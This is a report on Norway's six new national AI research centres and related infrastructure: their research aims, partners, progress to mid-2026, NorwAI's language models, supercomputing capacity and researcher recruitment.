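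In one project, law professor Jan-Ove Færstad will study how well AI handles complex legal reasoning and how this shows in students' exam reasoning. Other researchers will develop learning systems for schools and working life. The centre will also draw up guidelines for safe and fair use of AI in learning. Its partners include the learning-game company Kahoot!, the municipalities' association KS and the Bergen fire department. By December 2025 it had 35 partners, five more than when it won the grant, according to the University of Bergen's *The AI Centre for the Empowerment of Human Learning has opened!*.

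### MishMash

MishMash studies what AI can and cannot do in creative work and how it changes the people who use it. Its director defines *creative AI* as machine systems that can produce results that are both novel and meaningful (Jensenius (2025), in *MishMash introduction*). The centre also wants to develop "CoCreative" systems, which work with an artist and leave the artist in control.

At the opening, violinist Victoria Johnson and composer Anders Tveit performed a piece in which machine-learning agents responded to the violin in real time. Other work packages deal with health, education, cultural heritage and the creative industries. The nearly 60 Norwegian partners include the music rights organisation TONO, the broadcaster NRK and the National Library.

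The work package on creative industries covers copyright and how to share the income from AI-generated work. *MishMash formally opened* (2026) reports a debate at the opening that raised several separate problems. Flu Hartberg, co-founder of the initiative KIKI, objected to models trained on other people's work without permission. Irina Eidsvold-Tøien of BI Norwegian Business School was concerned about AI copies of dead singers and wanted the law to protect a person's voice and likeness as a human right. Benedikte Wallace of UiO, who trains models on dancers' movements, raised the issue of the dancers' consent and royalties.

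These problems need different solutions. A licence might pay an author whose book is in a training set, but copyright protects works and does not by itself give a singer ownership of the sound of their voice. The participants agreed that clear rules were urgently needed. Agreeing on what those rules should be is harder, because the centre's partners include both rights holders and people who want to build new tools.

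### Work that bears on the safety of advanced AI

Several of the centres do research that could make advanced AI safer, although none has this as its main aim. Sigrun Aasland, the minister of research and higher education, said at AID's opening that the government wants Norway to be the best in the world at the "safe use of AI" (Aasland (2026), in *Tale på åpning av KI-senteret AID, Norwegian Centre on AI for decisions*). The phrase fits the centres' work, most of which concerns particular systems in hospitals, industry, schools and public offices.

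On interpretability, TRUST's lawyers and technologists study whether technical explanations of a system can meet legal requirements for accountability, including those in the EU's AI Act. SURE-AI works on the mathematical principles behind models. Neither centre's description mentions safety research that traces what happens inside large language models. SURE-AI works most directly on robustness, and AID contributes methods for acting safely under uncertainty.

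Control of AI agents comes up in three centres. NCEI's robots will plan and act by themselves, and a UiO-led work package covers their ethics and safety. Some of AID's partners want full autonomy in systems where a bad decision has immediate physical effects. Frøseth's project in TRUST may be the most relevant to a future with many AI agents, because systems from different owners can cause harm together even if each is safe alone. AID's plan for small models that call on each other would be an obvious case to study.

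The research aims that the Research Council and the hosts describe do not include studying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though individual projects may still use or test them. The aims also do not include the risk that highly capable AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. The University of Bergen lists "loss of human control" as a risk of hybrid intelligence, but in a discussion of learning and work, where it probably means that people leave too much of their judgement to a tool.

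Some of the centres' methods will be more useful than others for more advanced systems. Rules for dividing liability can apply to a capable agent as well as to a simple one. Mathematical guarantees are harder to transfer. A proof about a power grid controller can rely on known equations and limits, but nobody can write equations for everything a general-purpose agent might encounter. Norway will therefore gain more expertise in using AI safely than in examining the most powerful models, which companies abroad develop.

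### Progress up to June 2026

The centres started at different speeds:

| Centre | Opening or kick-off | Agreement with the Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| NCEI | 25–26 November 2025 | Signed by April 2026 |
| SURE-AI | 1 December 2025 | Signed by April 2026 |
| AI LEARN | 3 December 2025 | Signed by April 2026 |
| AID | 27 January 2026 | Expected within days in mid-June 2026 |
| MishMash | 8 April 2026 | Signed by April 2026 |
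| TRUST | Work planned from early 2026 | Approved on 29 May 2026 |

The date for NCEI comes from NTNU's *News & events*, and the plan for TRUST comes from DHIS2, a health-data project with links to UiO. The status of the agreements comes from the April papers and the Research Council of Norway's *Saksliste Møte PS-TEKNO 3/26* (2026), prepared for the portfolio board's meeting on 17 June. Five of the six centres had signed their agreements a year after the award.

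TRUST and AID needed an extended deadline, and Kongsberg Maritime, a supplier of ship technology, withdrew from both. The Research Council gives no reasons. The number of partners cannot fully explain the delay, because MishMash has nearly 60 and signed earlier. Rights to the results may have been harder to settle in the two centres with many large industrial companies. The June papers mention a new project, run with two ministries, on problems in agreements between research organisations and business, mainly those involving intellectual property.

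AI LEARN is to train 16 doctoral candidates at UiB and NTNU. For MishMash, NTNU planned to hire two doctoral candidates, one for artistic performance and one for health and well-being, with an application deadline in April (*MishMash up and running* (2025)). UiB planned to advertise two doctoral positions connected to TRUST during 2026.

The board papers from April and June contain no research findings from any of the centres. The performances at MishMash's opening were demonstrations by artists and researchers in its network. On the same day, Jensenius presented a scale of "artistic readiness", a counterpart to the scale engineers use to show how close a technology is to practical use. He proposes it for judging artistic research, but has yet to show that different judges would give the same work the same score.

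Major results were unlikely so soon. In June 2025, Jensenius planned to recruit in the spring of 2026 and be fully running that autumn, and doctoral fellows who start then will need time to design their studies and collect data. TRUST, the last of the six centres to present to the portfolio board, was due to do so at the board's next meeting, planned for 24 September.

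## What the centres depend on: older AI centres, computing power and researchers

Norway already had several national centres for AI research when the government promised the AI billion, and they continue alongside the six new ones. Most belong to one of two older Research Council schemes. A Centre for Research-based Innovation (SFI) brings research groups together with companies that do their own research, in fields that matter for innovation and value creation, according to NTNU's *Norwegian Centre for Research-based Innovation SFI*. A Centre of Excellence (SFF) does basic research, and the Research Council chooses it for its scientific quality.

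| | SFI | SFF | AI centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Innovation with companies and public users | Basic research | AI research that is also useful outside the centre |
| Longest duration | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Companies | Must take part and contribute | Need not take part | User partners must take part; small firms can get half their costs, large firms nothing |
| Disciplines | Whatever the subject requires | Whatever the subject requires | Technology together with social science or the humanities |

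The AI centres run for less time than the SFIs but have much more money per year. According to Forskningsrådet's *Årsrapport 2025*, the eight SFIs that won grants in 2025 share NOK 768 million. That averages 96 million each, or 12 million a year over eight years, compared with up to 40 million a year for an AI centre. An SFI has time to train one group of doctoral students, learn from their work and hire another, but an AI centre that spends its first year on agreements and recruitment probably has time for only one group.

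### The older centres

NorwAI at NTNU, Visual Intelligence at UiT and MediaFutures at UiB are SFIs that started in 2020 and end in 2028. Researchers at Visual Intelligence develop machine learning for images, such as medical scans and satellite pictures. MediaFutures works with Norwegian media companies on responsible media technology. Integreat at UiO is an SFF that started in 2023 and can run until 2033. Its researchers combine machine learning with existing knowledge, which helps when data are scarce.

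Some accounts place one of the six AI centres at UiT, possibly because UiT hosts Visual Intelligence, a national centre that works on AI but under a different scheme. Fahlvik made the same distinction in her interview with NTNU, counting the SFIs as part of the yearly AI spending to which the AI billion was added.

Neither scheme extends a centre's funding beyond the maximum term. The three SFI groups will have to find other funding in 2028, and the AI centres will have to do so two years later.

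### NorwAI's language models

NorwAI has 12 company partners and aims to train 25 doctoral candidates and postdoctoral researchers during its lifetime, according to NorwAI (2025). Its best-known work is NorLLM, a family of language models for Norwegian and other Scandinavian languages. Gulla, Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *NorwAI's Large Language Models* that Norwegian, which has about five million speakers, has missed out on much of the progress in language technology.

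The models came out in May 2024. Feedback was mostly positive, but several users said the models could not generally replace the large international ones. In *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*, Gulla replied that they were never meant to. He also admitted that some of the training data contained more copyrighted material than the centre had hoped.

NorwAI, the National Library and a language technology group at UiO applied together for a national centre for language modelling, but the application failed. Jon Atle Gulla, who directs NorwAI, had expected the new centre to take over much of the general work and train many general Norwegian models, so that NorwAI could concentrate on adapting models to particular industries.

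NorwAI went ahead with its part of the plan anyway. In September 2025, its *A new NorLLM roadmap* announced a gradual move from pretraining general models to fine-tuning specialised ones. In *pretraining*, which takes most of the computing power, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. *Fine-tuning* adjusts a pretrained model with a much smaller set of examples. For a hospital, NorwAI might train an existing model further on clinical text to teach it the terminology, then on examples of instructions and good answers.

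In the third step, alignment, developers adjust a model's behaviour to what people want from it. Gulla wrote in April 2025 that NorwAI would do only limited alignment because it lacked the resources. This is a weakness for medical use, since a model can use the correct medical terms and still give advice that doctors should not follow.

The first specialised models are for managing large construction projects. NorwAI is also planning work with St. Olavs Hospital and the bank DNB. It still does some work on general models. In 2025 it began training Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, on more Norwegian text free of copyrighted material. Telenor was to host the resulting model so that organisations without their own machines could use it.

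NorwAI reports that early experiments with the media group Schibsted suggest its fine-tuned models can compete with much larger international ones, but it gives no figures. The change of plan still seems right for an SFI with three years left, because companies can use a model fine-tuned for their field, and a small research centre cannot keep up with the largest developers.

The National Library now does much of the general work. It launched new models in its Borealis series in August 2026, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). The series covers both written forms of Norwegian, speech transcription and Sami. The library handled copyright differently from NorwAI, training on protected newspaper text under an agreement that pays the publishers. Norway therefore got new language models without an AI centre for them, although a centre would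 also have funded research on how to build such models.

### The Norwegian Open AI Lab

The Norwegian Open AI Lab at NTNU brings together AI research, teaching and company partners. It grew out of a laboratory that Telenor, NTNU and SINTEF opened in Trondheim in 2017. It is not an SFI, an SFF or an AI centre, and it is unrelated to the American company OpenAI.

Støre visited the lab on 6 June 2023, three months before he promised the AI billion. Its leader at the time, Heri Ramampiaro, told him about NorHEAD, a headache research centre that was to use machine learning to adapt treatment to each patient, according to NTNU's *Kick-off new national digitalisation strategy* (2023).

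### The maritime centre

The Norwegian Maritime AI Centre at NTNU is harder to classify. It is a national research centre for AI and runs for five years, but it came out of a separate call, and the Research Council of Norway (2025) describes it as an addition to the six centres, funded "through other means".

The announcement does not name the budget that funded the grant. The money most likely came from funds for maritime research, because the portfolio board for energy and transport awarded the grant and the call required the research to fit the Research Council's priorities for that field. Science|Business republished the announcement under a headline that incorrectly gives the grant as €100 million instead of NOK 100 million.

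The conditions are closer to those of an SFI than the length suggests. The Research Council of Norway's *Maritime Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence* required work in the technology and innovation tracks but not on societal consequences. At least five user partners had to be maritime companies, and the centre lists 21 companies as partners. Large companies can recover up to 30 per cent of their costs instead of nothing, and public bodies can recover at most half instead of the full amount.

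The Norwegian Maritime AI Centre says its researchers plan to adapt foundation models to shipping and test them in 13 major use cases, from ship design to navigation and maintenance. The call included a request for the centre to seek cooperation with the six AI centres. NCEI, the centre for embodied AI, is an obvious partner because it is at the same university and develops robots for the sea.

### Computing power

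None of these grants pays for a supercomputer. The expert group left large infrastructure out of its advice, and neither the call for AI centres nor the maritime call covered major equipment. But the Research Council's main board wrote in the Forskningsrådet report for 2025 that good research on AI and quantum technology requires more high-performance computing.

In August 2024 the Research Council recommended spending NOK 2.6 billion on infrastructure for high-performance computing, and in January 2025 it raised the figure to 3.4 billion over five years, according to Forskningsrådet's *Slik bør Norge investere 3,4 milliarder til infrastruktur for tungregning* (2025). The extra 800 million was for research and development that public bodies need. Tveit, the council's chief executive, said the investment had to be seen together with the AI billion. The council wanted to build on Sigma2, the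 company that runs Norway's shared supercomputers, to create one supplier for both researchers and important parts of the public sector.

The newest of these is Olivia, which opened in a former mine in the summer of 2025. According to Sigma2's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), it cost NOK 225 million and started with 304 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training AI models. It was running at full capacity by October.

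That month the government proposed NOK 380 million for the national supercomputers over two years. Sigma2 welcomed this in *Government Secures Norway's Short-Term Computing Needs* (2025) as their first permanent place in the state budget. But the proposal provides 190 million a year, far below the 680 million the Research Council had recommended. Adding the NOK 50 million that Sigma2 receives every year and 20.7 million a year for work on language models brings the total to only about 261 million. The two-year funding also runs out in 2027, while the centres continue until 2030.

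Capacity has grown since then. Sigma2's *Olivia expands* (2026) reported in February that the machine had gained 144 GPUs, an increase of almost half. In August the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC signed the contract for LUMI-AI, a new machine in Kajaani, Finland. Norway contributes €20.4 million, or about NOK 220 million, and gets just over 3 per cent of the capacity.

That share will give Norway more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). Norway gets more for roughly the same price, partly because the chips are newer. But LUMI-AI will not start until the second half of 2027, when the AI centres will be about two years into their grants.

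More machines will not necessarily give the centres more computing time. According to Forskningsrådet, the universities in Bergen, Oslo, Trondheim and Tromsø together pay Sigma2 about NOK 53 million a year, and this covers part of their use. Projects pay for anything beyond that. If a centre at UiO needs more time than the university's contribution covers, it may have to use grant money that could have paid researchers. Sigma2 is also opening its computing services to companies and public bodies through a national "AI factory", and these users will compete for some of the same capacity.

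The shortage will affect the centres differently. AID and SURE-AI both aim for small models and can do much of their work on modest machines. NCEI needs more computing power for its world models and simulations. A lack of computing power would also have seriously constrained the rejected centre for language modelling.

There is still no decision on anything close to 3.4 billion. In September 2026, 18 research infrastructure projects received NOK 1.24 billion, but Teknisk Ukeblad's *1,2 milliarder kroner til forskningsutstyr* doesn't mention a supercomputer among them. The largest application was for clean rooms and equipment for micro- and nanotechnology. According to Seglsten's *Bruker 2,2 milliarder på digitaliseringstiltak* (2026), the government's 2027 budget proposal has NOK 2.2 billion for AI and digitalisation, but only about 120 million of that is for the AI initiative.

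### Researchers

In the Digi.no article *Vi bygger KI-slott* (August 2026), the IT architect Jasvinder Sadana asks who will work in the new centres. He supports the investment but argues that research policy and recruitment policy belong together. He points out that parliament considered a state fund for AI infrastructure in the spring of 2025 but prioritised the research centres instead.

Sadana cites Statistics Norway, which counted 10,500 labour immigrants in 2025, the fewest in twenty years. A report commissioned by Finance Norway, the financial industry's association, found that the country had 116,000 ICT specialists in 2024 and would need 128,000 by 2030. About 6,000 people complete an ICT degree each year. Sadana adds that more than 16,000 technology jobs were vacant in June 2026.

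The figures are weak evidence about the centres. The immigration statistics cover every occupation and leave out citizens of the other Nordic countries, although Sadana names Sweden as a place where Norwegian firms recruit. The projected growth is 12,000 specialists in six years, while Norwegian institutions would produce about 36,000 graduates in the same period. Many of the graduates will replace people who retire or will work in other fields, so there may still be a shortage, but these numbers are not enough to estimate its size. The vacancies are better evidence that employers have trouble hiring now.

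Most ICT specialists are not researchers, and the centres need relatively few people. AI LEARN is to train 16 doctoral candidates on a grant of NOK 200 million. The maritime centre plans for about 25 doctoral candidates and five postdoctoral researchers on NOK 100 million. If the six AI centres hired numbers per krone between these two, they would take on roughly 90 to 350 junior researchers, which is at most 3 per cent of the growth in Sadana's figures.

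Recruitment is still not easy, because all the centres are hiring at about the same time, in the same few subjects, and competing with companies for people who know machine learning well. Sadana describes IT jobs that stayed open for months because no suitable specialist applied. The number of qualified applicants for each research position would test his argument much better than the total number of ICT workers.

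In 2025 the Research Council started a scheme for talented researchers from outside Europe who want to live and work in Norway. Eidum (2025) reports in *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative* that UiT got a private contribution from Aker Nscale, which agreed to spend NOK 100 million over ten years on AI expertise in Narvik and the rest of northern Norway.

In its 2027 budget proposal, the government also wants universities to prioritise health, technology and science when they decide which courses to offer. Klaus Mohn, rector of the University of Stavanger, says in *Urolig over styringsiveren* (Christensen and Loge, 2026) that the government has not demonstrated a large long-term need for technology graduates. He thinks surveys of today's labour market are a poor guide to the next 15 to 20 years, especially when technology is changing so much. New students would in any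 case graduate too late to fill most of the centres' positions, since a student who starts a five-year master's programme in 2027 finishes in 2032.

A general cut of 0.8 per cent for all universities and university colleges would pay for the new priorities. Krogh, the OsloMet rector who had criticised the AI billion in 2023, warned on behalf of the sector that this would leave the institutions less flexibility. The cut could become a problem for the AI centres towards the end of their grants. Doctoral and postdoctoral positions are temporary, and the universities will need money for permanent jobs to keep the people the centres have trained.
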